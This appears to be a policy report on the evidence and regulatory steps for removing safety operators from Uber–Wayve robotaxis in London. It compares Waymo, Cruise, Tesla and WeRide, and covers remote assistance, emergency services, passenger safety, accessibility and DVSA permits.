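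Estimating crash risk from near misses requires knowing how many near misses occur for each crash, and the ratio for human drivers may not hold for software. A person who often brakes late will probably hit something eventually, but a neural network might keep a safe distance from every vehicle it recognises and then, with no earlier near miss, hit one it doesn't recognise. Near misses are therefore most useful for finding specific weaknesses, such as passing cyclists too closely.

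Minor collisions are more direct evidence of safety, but British police statistics leave out crashes in which nobody is hurt, so they provide no official rate to compare with. Kalra and Paddock give an American figure of 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. To show that its cars do no worse, a company would need 1.6 million crash-free miles, which 15 cars could drive in less than three years. However, a low rate of minor collisions doesn't necessarily mean a low rate of fatal ones.

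Scenario tests put the software through a list of dangerous situations, some reconstructed from real crashes, instead of waiting for them to come up on the road. In a week, they can cover situations the fleet might not meet in a century. But a list built from human crashes reflects the mistakes human drivers make, and the software will make some of its own. Even if the software passes every test, researchers can't work out its crash rate unless they know how often each situation occurs on the road and how much of the danger the list leaves out.

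Simulators can cover enormous mileage, but their results depend on how the simulated people behave, so high mileage without a collision doesn't by itself show that a car is safe. In *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026), a trial run with a standard model of a following driver produced no collisions, because the model always kept a very large gap. The researchers had to add more aggressive drivers before they could learn anything about risk from the simulation.

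Waymo has more driving data than almost anyone, but it doesn't rely on any one of these methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that neither simulation nor actual driving can justify a confident decision by itself. The methods work best together when the company uses each to check the others. If simulation predicts one minor collision per 100,000 miles and the cars have one per 20,000 miles on the road, the simulator is wrong, and the company can find that out without anyone getting seriously hurt.

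### What Wayve has published about London

As of early December 2026, there are no known public figures for how many miles Wayve's software has driven in London, how often operators have taken over, or how many collisions the cars have had. Kaity Fischer of Wayve said in June that its cars run "24/7, 365 in London" (Highways News, *Wayve’s Fischer says London driverless car novelty will wear off ‘within minutes’*), but without the number of cars or miles, that is little help in judging how much evidence there is.

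The figures Wayve does publicise describe geographic breadth. They include the 500 cities and, according to the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, training data from more than 70 countries. They don't include crashes or miles driven, so nobody can use them to calculate a crash rate.

The gap matters in London because people dispute even much better data. The London Assembly's *How safe are Robocabs?* (2026) notes that sceptics consider comparisons between automated and human driving misleading and the mileage too small, even though Waymo (2026) can cite 170 million driverless miles in the United States. Waymo also lets the public download its crash data by city. Wayve has no driverless passenger service in London yet, but it could publish data from its supervised driving. For each software version, it could report its miles, its collisions, its takeovers and how it defines them, and how many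 of those takeovers ended in contact when it replayed them.

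## How other companies removed their safety operators, and what followed

Waymo, Cruise, Tesla and WeRide have all carried the public in cars with nobody at the wheel. Waymo took the longest to do so, and its cars now have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. Cruise closed after one of its cars dragged an injured woman along a San Francisco street and the company failed to tell regulators about the dragging. Tesla and WeRide have published too little for outsiders to judge how safe their driverless cars are. Waymo's record is good evidence that driverless taxis can be safe in a big city, but much weaker evidence that Wayve's would be.

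### Five removals compared

| Case | Driving with operators | Who had to agree | Steps in between | Driverless rides for the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, Phoenix | About 3.5 million miles in several states by late 2017 | No permit; from 2018, a written statement to the state | Employees in the back seat (2017), then selected riders (2019) | October 2020 |
| Waymo, San Francisco | Years of testing; passengers with operators from August 2021 | Two state agencies | Employees (March 2022), then selected riders without a fare | Paid rides from August 2023; open to everyone in June 2024 |
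| Cruise, San Francisco | About five years and 2 million miles | The same two agencies | Attendant in the passenger seat (2020), then employees (2021) | February 2022, at night; paid rides at all hours approved in August 2023 |
| Tesla, Austin | Seven months with a monitor in the car; 250,000 miles by October 2025 | No permit specific to driverless cars at the time | Invited riders in a limited area; tests with empty cars | January 2026, in a few cars |
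| WeRide, Abu Dhabi | Robotaxis in the city from 2021; on Uber from December 2024 | Federal government and the city's transport authority | Driverless tests (2025) | November 2025, on Yas Island |

Waymo removed the operator from some of its cars in Arizona three years before it offered driverless rides to everyone there, and it expanded slowly at first. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group funded by insurers, reports that Waymo drove 74,000 driverless miles in Phoenix in 2020 and 20.9 million in 2024. Human drivers in Phoenix would average about a third of one police-reported crash over 74,000 miles. The 2020 mileage was therefore too low to show much about safety, but it also limited the harm the cars could have done if they were unsafe.

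In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) decides whether a company may test or deploy driverless cars, and the Public Utilities Commission decides whether they may carry passengers and charge them. Cruise had to get separate approvals to test without a driver, to carry passengers and to charge fares. Its first paid rides could run only at night, on some San Francisco streets and at up to 30 mph. The city had no veto, and when its officials objected to the expansion in August 2023, the commission still approved it. TfL has more power than the city did, because it can refuse consent.

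Tesla put its monitor in the front passenger seat, where the monitor could stop the car but not steer it. Uber and Wayve probably couldn't do the same for paid rides in London, because neither the minicab rules nor the pilot scheme would allow it. These restrictions wouldn't apply to an attendant who only helped passengers, and using one might be a sensible way to start.

Abu Dhabi is the closest precedent for Uber's London plan, because Uber's customers there first rode with WeRide's operators and then, about a year later, without them. But WeRide had run robotaxis in the city for three years before it partnered with Uber. Uber has also offered rides in Waymo's cars in Austin and Atlanta, though Waymo had already run driverless services elsewhere. As far as is known, Wayve has not run a driverless passenger service anywhere.

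### The Cruise collision

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in central San Francisco against the lights when a hit-and-run driver hit her, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The Cruise car braked, but hit her and ran over her before it stopped.

The Cruise car might have attracted little blame for its part in the crash if it had stayed where it was. But its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the road. It drove about 20 feet at up to 7 mph, with the woman trapped underneath, before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries. Engineers Cruise later hired concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and wouldn't have driven on without checking.

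Cruise's cars had driven about 2 million miles with operators, but those miles could hardly have exposed this fault. After any serious crash, the operator would have taken over and got out to look, so the software almost never had to respond on its own. Any company that removes its operators therefore has to test separately how the car behaves after a collision. A damaged car should usually pull out of traffic, but it's important that it can recognise the exceptions.

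Cruise then made things much worse by how it reported the crash. The next day, its staff met officials from the DMV, the mayor's office and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging by then, but nobody from the company mentioned it aloud in the meetings. In several of them, Cruise staff played a video of the crash and left the officials to notice the dragging for themselves, but a poor internet connection seems to have interrupted the video. Cruise also left the dragging out of its press statements and its first written reports to NHTSA.

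The DMV said it had seen footage only up to the first stop and had learned about the rest from another agency. It suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, saying that the cars weren't safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. The Public Utilities Commission suspended Cruise's passenger permit the same day. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned in November.

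The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, didn't find that staff had set out to deceive regulators. It blamed poor leadership, mistakes of judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. Even so, Cruise agreed in September 2024 to pay NHTSA $1.5 million for incomplete reports. In November it admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report to influence an investigation, and paid another $500,000. General Motors, which owned Cruise and had spent more than $10 billion on it, stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

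Britain's 24-hour deadline for reporting serious events in a pilot wouldn't have solved this problem, since Cruise was talking to officials within a day. Requiring the company to hand over the complete recording, with a written account of everything the car did, would have been more useful.

Cruise had also reported that, over their first million driverless miles, its cars were in 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hailing drivers in similar conditions. That figure may have been right, but it couldn't be used to predict what a car would do in a rare kind of crash, or how the company would behave afterwards. Cruise's cars may have driven less well than Waymo's. Using federal crash reports, Teoh and colleagues judged that the car was, or might have been, the main contributor in 9 of Cruise's 41 more serious driverless crashes (22%) and 10 of Waymo's 64 (16%), though with so few crashes the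 difference could easily be chance.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. It compares its crashes with the number expected of human drivers over the same distance in the five urban areas where it has driven the most. The comparison includes crashes regardless of who was at fault, and injuries to anyone involved, inside or outside the Waymo car.

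| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 85–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74–94% |

The intervals account for chance variation in the crash counts but not for errors in the human benchmark, which is assumed to be exact. Waymo builds that benchmark from police records and traffic estimates. It leaves out motorways, gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, and raises the injury figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police.

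The peer-reviewed version of this analysis, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), covers 56.7 million miles to January 2025. The largest difference was in crashes between vehicles at junctions, where Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 96% lower than the human benchmark (95% interval 87–99%).

IIHS reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Teoh and colleagues read the description of every crash that driverless car companies had reported to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. In 50 million driverless miles, Waymo had 64 such crashes, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers. Waymo's rate was 68% lower (95% interval 60–75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

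Crash rates matter here because the number of crashes rises as a fleet grows. Enrico (2026) reports in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles* that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled while its rate per mile fell. Londoners would probably see similar headlines if a driverless service expanded in the city.

Waymo has had regulatory problems despite its low crash rate. It had to recall its software in December 2025 after its cars repeatedly and illegally passed stopped school buses in Austin. The following month, one of its cars hit a nine-year-old near a school in California, causing minor injuries, and federal investigators opened an inquiry. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph and that an attentive human driver would have hit the child at about 14 mph. Even if that is right, a British assessor could ask whether a careful driver would have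 been doing 17 mph near a school at drop-off time.

Nothing comparable exists for the other companies. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (IIHS, 2026) notes that companies must report crashes but not miles, and that only Waymo voluntarily discloses its driverless mileage. Without mileage data, researchers can study only what kinds of crashes a company has, as *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) does for every company that reports to NHTSA. That can reveal a weakness at junctions, for instance, but not how often the company's cars crash per mile.

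### Objections to the comparison

Waymo's measured safety advantage depends heavily on the benchmark. For San Francisco, Waymo uses a human rate of 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the gap comes from Waymo's allowance for unreported crashes. Much of the rest is probably geography, because Waymo's figure focuses on the busy streets it serves, while the IIHS figure covers a wider urban area that includes Oakland. Waymo's approach seems fairer for a taxi service in a city centre, but it also makes Waymo look much safer. Waymo's own San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below its chosen benchmark. Against the lower IIHS figure, a deliberately harsh comparison, it is still 47% below.

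Both benchmarks also include drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) called this bar "way too low", and it is lower than Britain's standard of a competent and careful driver. Waymo replies that it wants to measure the effect on roads as they are, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. A related complaint is that Waymo's cars are newer than average, but a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles compared them with recent human-driven cars that have modern safety features. It found 90% fewer injury claims for Waymo, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

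If careful drivers had half as many injury crashes as the average driver, Waymo's 82% reduction would become 64% when measured against them. Waymo would fall behind only if careful drivers had less than a fifth as many as the average driver. This seems unlikely, since careful drivers still get hit by other people, so Waymo's cars probably meet something like the British standard in the places where they drive.

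Those places are limited. Analysts complain that the cars use only urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). The published comparisons exclude motorways for both sides, so easy motorway miles don't distort them, but they also don't show whether Waymo can handle motorways. *Waymo takes autonomous taxis off US motorways* (Robinson, 2026) reports that Waymo suspended its motorway rides across the United States in 2026 after a spate of incidents. Waymo's main cities also get almost no snow.

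Deaths are still too rare for a firm comparison. At the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would have had about three deaths over 271 million miles, so even a record with none would barely be statistically significant. Waymo's record does include a death. In January 2025 a man died when a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles to compare deaths alone, and groups them with serious injuries. It also points to simulations of real fatal crashes in an Arizona suburb. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are encouraging, within the limits of any simulation based on human crashes.

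Another objection is that empty cars make the injury figures look better, because they have no occupants to injure. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymo crashes involved empty cars. Empty cars can't explain the whole difference, because airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes in which they deployed also fell by 82%. But empty miles still matter for London. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) found that Waymo now drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger. The crash rate would be almost twice as high if measured per mile with a passenger on board. Human minicabs also drive around empty, so the fairest comparison would be with them, but Waymo says there are no suitable public data.

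Waymo's own staff wrote the most favourable studies, which is a good reason to check them. Outsiders can do this unusually well because crash reports are compulsory and anyone can download Waymo's data. Carol Flannagan, a road safety researcher at the University of Michigan, said in Waymo (2026)'s June update that the consistency of the results across cities strengthens the conclusions. IIHS is independent of Waymo, but it also had to rely on the company's mileage figures. Waymo would have had to overstate its miles about threefold to cancel out the difference IIHS found, which would be a serious fraud and probably hard to hide.

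Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when driverless cars arrived there, questioned companies' safety claims in evidence to the London Assembly. In 2023 his agency had asked California to expand the services more slowly and collect better data first. The crash data have improved greatly since then, so doubts on that point now look weaker. But San Francisco had also complained about cars that stopped or hesitated in the wrong place. Waymo's crash statistics include collisions in which someone drives into a stopped Waymo, but not cases in which a Waymo only blocks a bus or fire engine. The London Assembly Transport Committee heard similar evidence about hesitation and unexpected manoeuvres, and remained unconvinced that results from American cities would apply to London.

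### What carries over to London

London has a medieval street plan and many roundabouts and cyclists. Pedestrians can legally cross almost any street wherever they like. In much of the United States that is jaywalking, so American drivers, and software trained on their driving, may have different expectations about who will step into the road.

Cyclist safety is the biggest gap in the independent evidence. Teoh and colleagues counted only three crashes between driverless Waymos and cyclists. The estimated rate was 19% higher than for human drivers, but the interval ran from 62% lower to more than three times higher, which is too wide to show which was safer. Waymo's newer figures are much better, with nine injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 65, but they come from cities where fewer people cycle than in London. Highways News' *Transport adviser issues driverless taxi safety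 warning* reports that a transport adviser in Westminster asked how driverless taxis would deal with cyclists "weaving" through queues, although the adviser thought the cars were likely to be safer than human drivers. In Cycling UK's *Driverless taxis in London must be bike safe*, Densham also sees "huge questions" about the safety of people on bikes. A company could answer both objections with data from its supervised driving in London, though neither shows that the cars are dangerous to cyclists there.

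Waymo's experience in Austin suggests that a service's first year in a new city can show little about how safe it is. By the end of 2024 Waymo had driven 555,000 driverless miles there, close to what London's 15 Wayve cars might drive in a year, and had two crashes of the kind a human driver would probably have reported. That rate was 3% higher than human drivers', but with only two crashes the true rate could have been anywhere from about an eighth of the human rate to nearly four times it. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and its rate of injury crashes was 84% below the human benchmark.

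Waymo has now repeated its good results in five urban areas, which makes similar results in a sixth more likely. This is only weak evidence that Wayve could do the same, because Waymo's cars have lidar, detailed maps and backup systems for steering and braking, and Wayve's current London cars probably lack at least some of these.

Tesla's cars resemble Wayve's more closely, since they rely on cameras and an end-to-end neural network and don't need high-definition maps. But Tesla doesn't publish its driverless mileage. By early 2026 it had reported more than a dozen robotaxi crashes in Austin, most of them with a monitor on board, and had withheld the descriptions of what happened. The best evidence therefore comes from a company whose system is a different kind from Wayve's.

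Wayve has an advantage over Waymo in London because its software has driven in left-hand traffic and on roundabouts for years, while Waymo's has done much less of this driving.

### Waymo in London

Waymo's London project may be the most useful comparison. The company announced in October 2025 that it would come to the city. In January 2026 it showed its cars at the London Transport Museum and hoped to have a service running by September, according to road.cc. Its cars began driving themselves in London on 14 April 2026 with a trained specialist at the wheel, according to a Waymo post that Supercar Blondie reproduced.

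September passed without a public driverless service. Waymo, which has by far the most driverless experience outside China, is not known to have got through the British process either. This suggests that a good American record isn't enough to make the process quick. It could also mean that Waymo found London harder than it expected or is waiting for TfL.

Waymo would need to show that its driverless record still applies to cars driving on the left among London's cyclists and buses, while Wayve, which knows the streets better, would need to show that its cars can do without an operator at all. If both companies published their London miles, collisions and takeovers in the same format, officials could at least see whether the two systems have trouble in the same places. A junction where both companies' cars regularly need help would be a good one to leave out of the first driverless service.

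## Who takes over the operator's other duties when the seat is empty

On a supervised ride, the operator can deal with a passenger who faints, a door left open or a fire engine that needs to get past. Avoiding difficult junctions wouldn't remove the need for this help. Without an operator, the software, control centre staff and crews on the street would share the work, and DVSA would have to accept the arrangements before granting an APS permit. The plans it asks for seem adequate when one car is in trouble, but weaker when many cars need help at once or a passenger needs someone physically there.

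### What the operator does besides driving

In a debate reported by TaxiPoint, one speaker told MPs that professional drivers do more than drive, and gave support for vulnerable passengers as an example. The table lists an operator's main duties in a minicab, who or what could take them over, and what the Department for Transport expects a company to show.

| Duty | Possible replacement | What the company must show |
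|---|---|---|
| Helping a disabled passenger in and out | An attendant, staff at the kerb, or an accessible car with an automatic ramp | An accessibility plan that covers getting in and out, including in an emergency |
| Noticing illness or assault | Cabin cameras, a panic button and support staff | A safeguarding policy, and a way to detect problems with passengers during the trip |
| Talking to police and firefighters | An emergency phone line, and software that responds to signals | An incident management plan, preferably written with the emergency services |
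| Moving the car out of the way | The software, a recovery crew, or a firefighter who takes manual control | A procedure for moving the car even when it has damage |
| Dealing with a fault | On-board monitoring and maintenance staff | Systems that detect faults during a trip, and plans for when those systems fail |
| Closing a door | The next passenger or a roving crew | Nothing specific, though an open door is a vehicle problem that the company should detect |

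A driverless car can't safely leave with a door open, and the Mach-E's doors don't close by themselves. Waymo has had this problem in the United States, and in Atlanta it tried paying DoorDash drivers to shut the doors. This is cheap in a city with many delivery drivers, but the car has to wait until one arrives.

Officials check the company's written procedures and then visit to watch staff carry them out. An assessor could test this well by leaving a door open without warning and timing the response.

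### How remote assistance works

The Department for Transport limits remote assistance to advice, which excludes driving the car by video link. A driverless car might need this advice when it comes up behind a van on a narrow street and can't determine whether the van is parked or about to move.

1. The car stops behind the van and sends a request to the control centre.
2. A remote assistant opens the request and sees live pictures from the car's cameras, perhaps with the path the software is considering.
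3. The assistant answers the car's question or suggests a way past, such as pulling out after the oncoming bus.
4. The software checks the suggestion against what its sensors detect, and decides whether and when to go. It does all the steering and braking.

Waymo describes its own system in much the same way and says that its software can reject the advice.

Wrong advice from a remote assistant can still be dangerous. According to the NTSB, the US accident investigator, a Waymo car in Austin prompted a remote assistant in January 2026 to confirm whether the vehicle ahead was a school bus with its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus. The software had correctly identified a possible school bus with its signals on, but the assistant's answer overrode it, so DVSA would do well to ask which decisions an assistant's answer can change.

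Because the assistant can only give advice, the car must also be safe while it waits for an answer. At 20 mph, the car travels 2.7 metres before pictures delayed by 0.3 seconds reach the assistant. If the assistant then takes five seconds to look and reply, a car that keeps going at that speed will have travelled 47 metres in total. The car therefore has to slow down or stop first, and a lost connection should delay the trip without making it more dangerous.

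The company has to give evidence about the connection. The department asks how much support the cars will need, how the connection performs on delay, bandwidth and coverage, and what the car does when the connection fails. In London, the evidence should cover tunnels and streets where a crowd has overloaded the mobile network.

Control-centre staff may be able to do more than give advice. In its guidance for the emergency services, the Department for Transport expects that a company may be able to stop a car remotely or release it to manual control. Stopping a car remotely is much less demanding than steering one, but it could still cause a crash on a fast road.

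### Staffing and vetting

The department doesn't set a ratio of assistants to cars. Cruise said in November 2023 that its cars received remote help 2–4% of the time and that it had about one assistant for every 15 to 20 cars. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that about 70 assistants were on duty at any time for about 3,000 cars, or one for every 43.

One assistant covering 20 cars that each need help 3% of the time would be busy about 60% of the time. If the cars' requests were unrelated, two or more cars would need help at once about 12% of the time, and at least one would have to wait. A larger team that shares requests can make such waits less common, but not when a power cut or flood affects every car. If each car instead needed help 20% of the time, the 20 cars would keep four assistants busy.

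A small London service might save less labour than people expect. Keeping two assistants on duty day and night takes about nine full-time staff, before allowing for holidays and sickness, even if there are only 15 cars. The service would also need cleaners, recovery crews and customer support.

Every job in the control centre needs its own risk assessment. The department wants companies to consider, for example, whether an employee can change a car's destination while passengers are inside, override a safety system or see personal data. DVSA then looks at training, working hours, drug and alcohol policies and, where health matters to the job, medical checks by a UK-registered doctor. A company must also say where its staff work and whether they can work from home. The department doesn't expressly rule out assistants abroad. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines, and the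 practice has been controversial in the United States.

Remote staff would face lighter criminal record checks than the operator. A minicab driver needs an enhanced check, which can show old convictions and relevant police information. The Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026) says that a basic check, which shows only unspent convictions, would be reasonable at first for remote staff, because they never meet passengers and the company would normally record what they do. This reasoning is more convincing for staff who answer questions about lost property than for those who can redirect a car with a lone passenger in it. The department has kept the option of requiring stricter checks for high-risk jobs.

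Uber and Wayve don't appear to have said which of them would provide remote assistance in London, where the assistants would work or how many cars each would handle. They don't need to settle this for the supervised service, because the operator is in the car.

### When cars block the street

San Francisco has had the most public trouble with driverless cars that stop in the wrong place. By August 2023, its fire department had logged 55 cases that year of the cars interfering with its work. In one, a Cruise car approached hoses at a fire, and firefighters smashed its front window to stop it.

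On 11 August 2023 about ten Cruise cars stopped in San Francisco's North Beach district and blocked traffic for around 15 minutes. Cruise blamed mobile network congestion from a music festival across the city. Six days later another Cruise car collided with a fire engine on an emergency call, and the state told the company to halve its fleet to no more than 50 driverless cars by day and 150 at night. A collision in October then ended Cruise's driverless service in the city.

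A much larger stoppage followed a fire at an electricity substation on 20 December 2025. About 130,000 homes and businesses lost power, and traffic lights went dark across a large part of San Francisco. Waymo's software could treat a dark junction as a four-way stop, and the company said its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that a backlog formed, and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service that evening. It didn't give the number of cars that had stopped in its account of the outage a few days later.

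Waymo then changed its software to give cars information about wider power cuts and make them cross dark junctions more decisively, and said it would improve its emergency plans. Since July 2026, emergency officials in California have also been able to order a company to keep its cars out of an area, and the company must direct the cars to leave or avoid it within two minutes.

A power cut could be harder to handle in London than in California, where drivers at dark traffic lights take turns as they would at a four-way stop. Under the Highway Code, British drivers should treat the junction as unmarked and proceed with great care. Nobody has priority, so drivers edge forward and watch each other, and a driverless car that moves cautiously might wait a long time.

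British applicants must have fallback plans for a lost connection, but stopping is a poor plan if every car does it at once. Several cars stopped on the approach to a hospital, for example, could delay an ambulance. DVSA could ask a company to disconnect its whole test fleet at the same time and show where the cars stop. This would be manageable with 15 cars, and DVSA would probably learn more from it than from a written plan.

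### What British guidance tells the emergency services

A police officer may not realise that a car is driverless, because companies don't have to mark their cars. However, the Department for Transport expects most to have visible sensors and recommends that companies give the emergency services a list of number plates. Officers can also look up the plate in the police vehicle database, where listed cars are flagged.

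The car must understand sirens, blue lights and hand signals from people with the legal power to direct traffic, including some roadworkers. If it doesn't, an officer can ring the company. The department recommends one emergency number that works whenever the cars are in use or parked in public. It doesn't specify how quickly someone has to answer, which seems a serious omission after what happened in San Francisco.

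Firefighters may have to move a car themselves, so the company should tell them how to take manual control and hand it back. It should also tell them how to disable the car, secure it so that it can't suddenly drive off, and free anyone who is trapped. A firefighter who takes control becomes responsible for the car's movements, which might make some reluctant to do it. If several companies start services with different procedures, crews will have to remember which one applies to each car, so it would be sensible to agree on a common one now.

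Companies are supposed to offer training, but firefighters don't have to accept it. In the consultation on permits, fire and rescue respondents also asked for cars to practise cutting people out of. After that consultation, ministers made one change to the draft regulations, allowing the emergency services to share more of the information they receive about the cars. The regulations went to Parliament on 23 April, as the roads minister, Lightwood, announced in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026). For the first pilots, however, the government is relying on companies to provide information about the cars voluntarily.

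### Alone in the car at night

Removing the operator removes the risk of assault by a driver, and some passengers will feel safer without a stranger at the wheel. But it also removes the only other adult who might notice that something is wrong. In the permit consultation, one professional body pointed out that minicab drivers often help to identify exploitation, for example by noticing a frightened child travelling with an adult. Other respondents worried about strangers getting into someone else's car, drug dealing, and passengers being left stranded.

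In San Francisco in 2024, two men stood in front of a Waymo car and pestered the woman inside for her phone number. A human driver could have reversed or edged forward, but a driverless car won't push past people in the road, so anyone can trap its passenger by standing in front of it. DVSA asks for a plan to deal with disruptive people, and this incident would be a good test of that plan.

Passengers must have a way to contact a person remotely, and the cabin must have CCTV or some other form of monitoring. The department suggests a panic button but doesn't require one. Staff who receive an alarm can talk to the passenger, call the police and perhaps send the car somewhere busier. Someone in the front seat can respond faster, although a minicab driver might not intervene in a fight.

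A passenger who has collapsed can't press a button, so either someone has to watch the video or software has to recognise that the passenger is ill rather than asleep. One emergency service respondent wanted live CCTV in a control room. That might help, but it means watching people on every journey, and the Information Commissioner's Office already considers automated vehicles' use of personal data high-risk. A reasonable compromise would be to record every trip but show staff the video only after an alarm or if a passenger doesn't leave the car at the destination.

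Uber's app already has an emergency button and lets riders share their trip with friends. Neither Uber nor Wayve is known to have published a plan for assaults or medical emergencies on a driverless ride in London, and the Assembly committee was unconvinced by the proposals it heard.

### Wheelchairs and guide dogs

The London Assembly Transport Committee notes that the cars in the current trials aren't wheelchair accessible. An operator can fold a manual wheelchair and lift it into the boot, but people who travel in heavy electric wheelchairs already can't use the cars. Without an operator, many people with folding wheelchairs would lose access too.

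DVSA requires companies to have an accessibility plan covering booking, communication with staff, assistance dogs, and how people with limited mobility get out if the service breaks down. Companies must also record and investigate problems that disabled passengers report. But in a ministerial statement on the UK Parliament website, the government said only that accessibility will be "a factor" in whether to grant a permit, so a plan without a wheelchair-accessible car doesn't seem to rule one out automatically.

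The company could instead send an accessible minicab with a human driver, as Waymo does in some American cities. That provides the journey, but the service isn't equal if the wait is longer, so DVSA should ask for waiting times. Some companies are considering attendants who would help passengers without having to monitor the driving. An automatic ramp would need no attendant, but a person or device must still secure the wheelchair, and a jammed ramp could leave a wheelchair user stuck inside. One local authority wanted companies to publish how often their ramps work.

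Driverless cars could make travel easier for some other disabled people. A speaker in a debate reproduced by Westminster Brief said the Royal National Institute of Blind People had welcomed Waymo's plans for London because they could let people with sight loss travel more spontaneously. Drivers sometimes illegally refuse guide dogs, and a driverless car would have no driver to refuse them. But a blind passenger would still have to find the right car on a busy kerb, with nobody to get out and meet them.

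The cabin screen in the Uber–Wayve cars is little help to someone who can't see it. The companies don't appear to have said how wheelchair users would travel on their driverless service.

### What goes into the permit application

DVSA first assesses the applicant's "good repute", which covers criminal convictions, experience of running passenger services, and any action that authorities have taken against earlier licences. TfL refused to renew Uber's London licence in 2017 and again in 2019, when it found that unauthorised drivers had put their photos on other drivers' accounts and carried passengers. Uber won new licences in court both times. It has since operated in London for several more years, so the refusals probably wouldn't prevent a permit, but an assessor could reasonably ask how Uber now checks who is working for it.

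An applicant must also show that it has enough money, using accounts, a bank statement or a guarantee, and must stay solvent while it holds the permit. This matters for safety because a company running out of cash may be tempted to cut control-centre staff.

The operational plan covers the ordinary running of the service, including where the cars go and park, who maintains them, insurance, staff training, complaints and accessibility. The deployment safety plan, which includes the safeguarding policy, covers what happens to passengers when something goes wrong, such as how they reach their destination after a breakdown and who talks to them during an evacuation.

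The incident management plan must ensure that the company records and investigates every incident involving passengers or the public, identifies the cause and learns from it. The company must also name the person responsible for these reports. Requiring a named person to sign them off makes sense after Cruise gave regulators incomplete reports.

DVSA charges no fee for now. It reads the documents, visits the company and inspects the cars before the service starts. The list of required plans is thorough, but the department rarely specifies the result a plan must achieve, such as how soon staff must answer a panic button. Two companies could therefore submit equally complete plans and offer very different protection.

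### Who would hold the permit, and for how long

Uber and Wayve haven't said which of them would apply for the permit. The department allows different companies to hold the permit and the vehicle special order, so Uber could hold the permit while Wayve took charge of the car. Uber seems the more natural permit holder because it has the customers, the booking system and long experience of minicab regulation. Wayve or a separate fleet company could also apply and use Uber for bookings.

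The permit holder remains responsible for the passenger service, including work done by contractors. If Uber held the permit and another firm ran the control centre, Uber would have to check that firm's work. If Uber replaced the firm, DVSA might have to vary the permit.

Uber might then offer rides with ordinary drivers, supervised rides and driverless rides in one app. Under the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a permit holder breaks the rules if it leads passengers to think a trip is under the permit when the permit couldn't cover it. The app would therefore need to make clear which kind of ride each passenger is getting.

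Permits can legally last up to five years, but the first ones will last about 12 to 18 months. In the consultation, 63% of respondents supported a shorter period at first. A company can apply for renewal between six and two months before its permit expires. With a 12-month permit, it could apply after six months of service, and would have to apply by the end of the tenth month to be sure of continuing while DVSA decided.

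### Reports, suspension and withdrawal

The permit holder must tell DVSA about critical incidents as soon as reasonably practicable, and within 24 hours of learning of them. These include:

- collisions, vehicle fires and failures of safety-critical parts;
- deaths, and injuries that need medical attention;
- safeguarding incidents;
- dangerous events that could have caused serious harm but didn't;
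- safety defects, including alleged ones.

A car's failure to reach a minimal risk condition counts as non-critical, as does a suspension of the service, so the company need only report them "without unreasonable delay". A repeat of the San Francisco blackout, with cars stuck in the road but nobody hurt, might therefore fall outside the 24-hour reporting rule unless officials regarded it as a dangerous event. DVSA could close this gap with a permit condition that treats any stoppage of several cars as critical.

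A permit must require its holder to publish what it does to protect passengers and meet the needs of older and disabled people. The government also envisages annual public figures for safety incidents, complaints, vehicles, trips and miles. That would give Londoners mileage figures, which Wayve hasn't published for its supervised cars.

The 2025 draft of *The Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026* lists nine circumstances in which officials can vary, suspend or withdraw a permit against the holder's wishes. They include a broken permit condition, a false statement in the application, serious or repeated traffic disruption, and unacceptable delay to an emergency worker. Officials can act before such a delay happens if they reasonably believe that a car will cause one.

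Another ground is that several cars have committed the same or similar traffic offences. This could matter a lot for Wayve, because cars running the same version of its software may all make the same mistake. If one misreads a new type of no-entry sign, the others probably will too.

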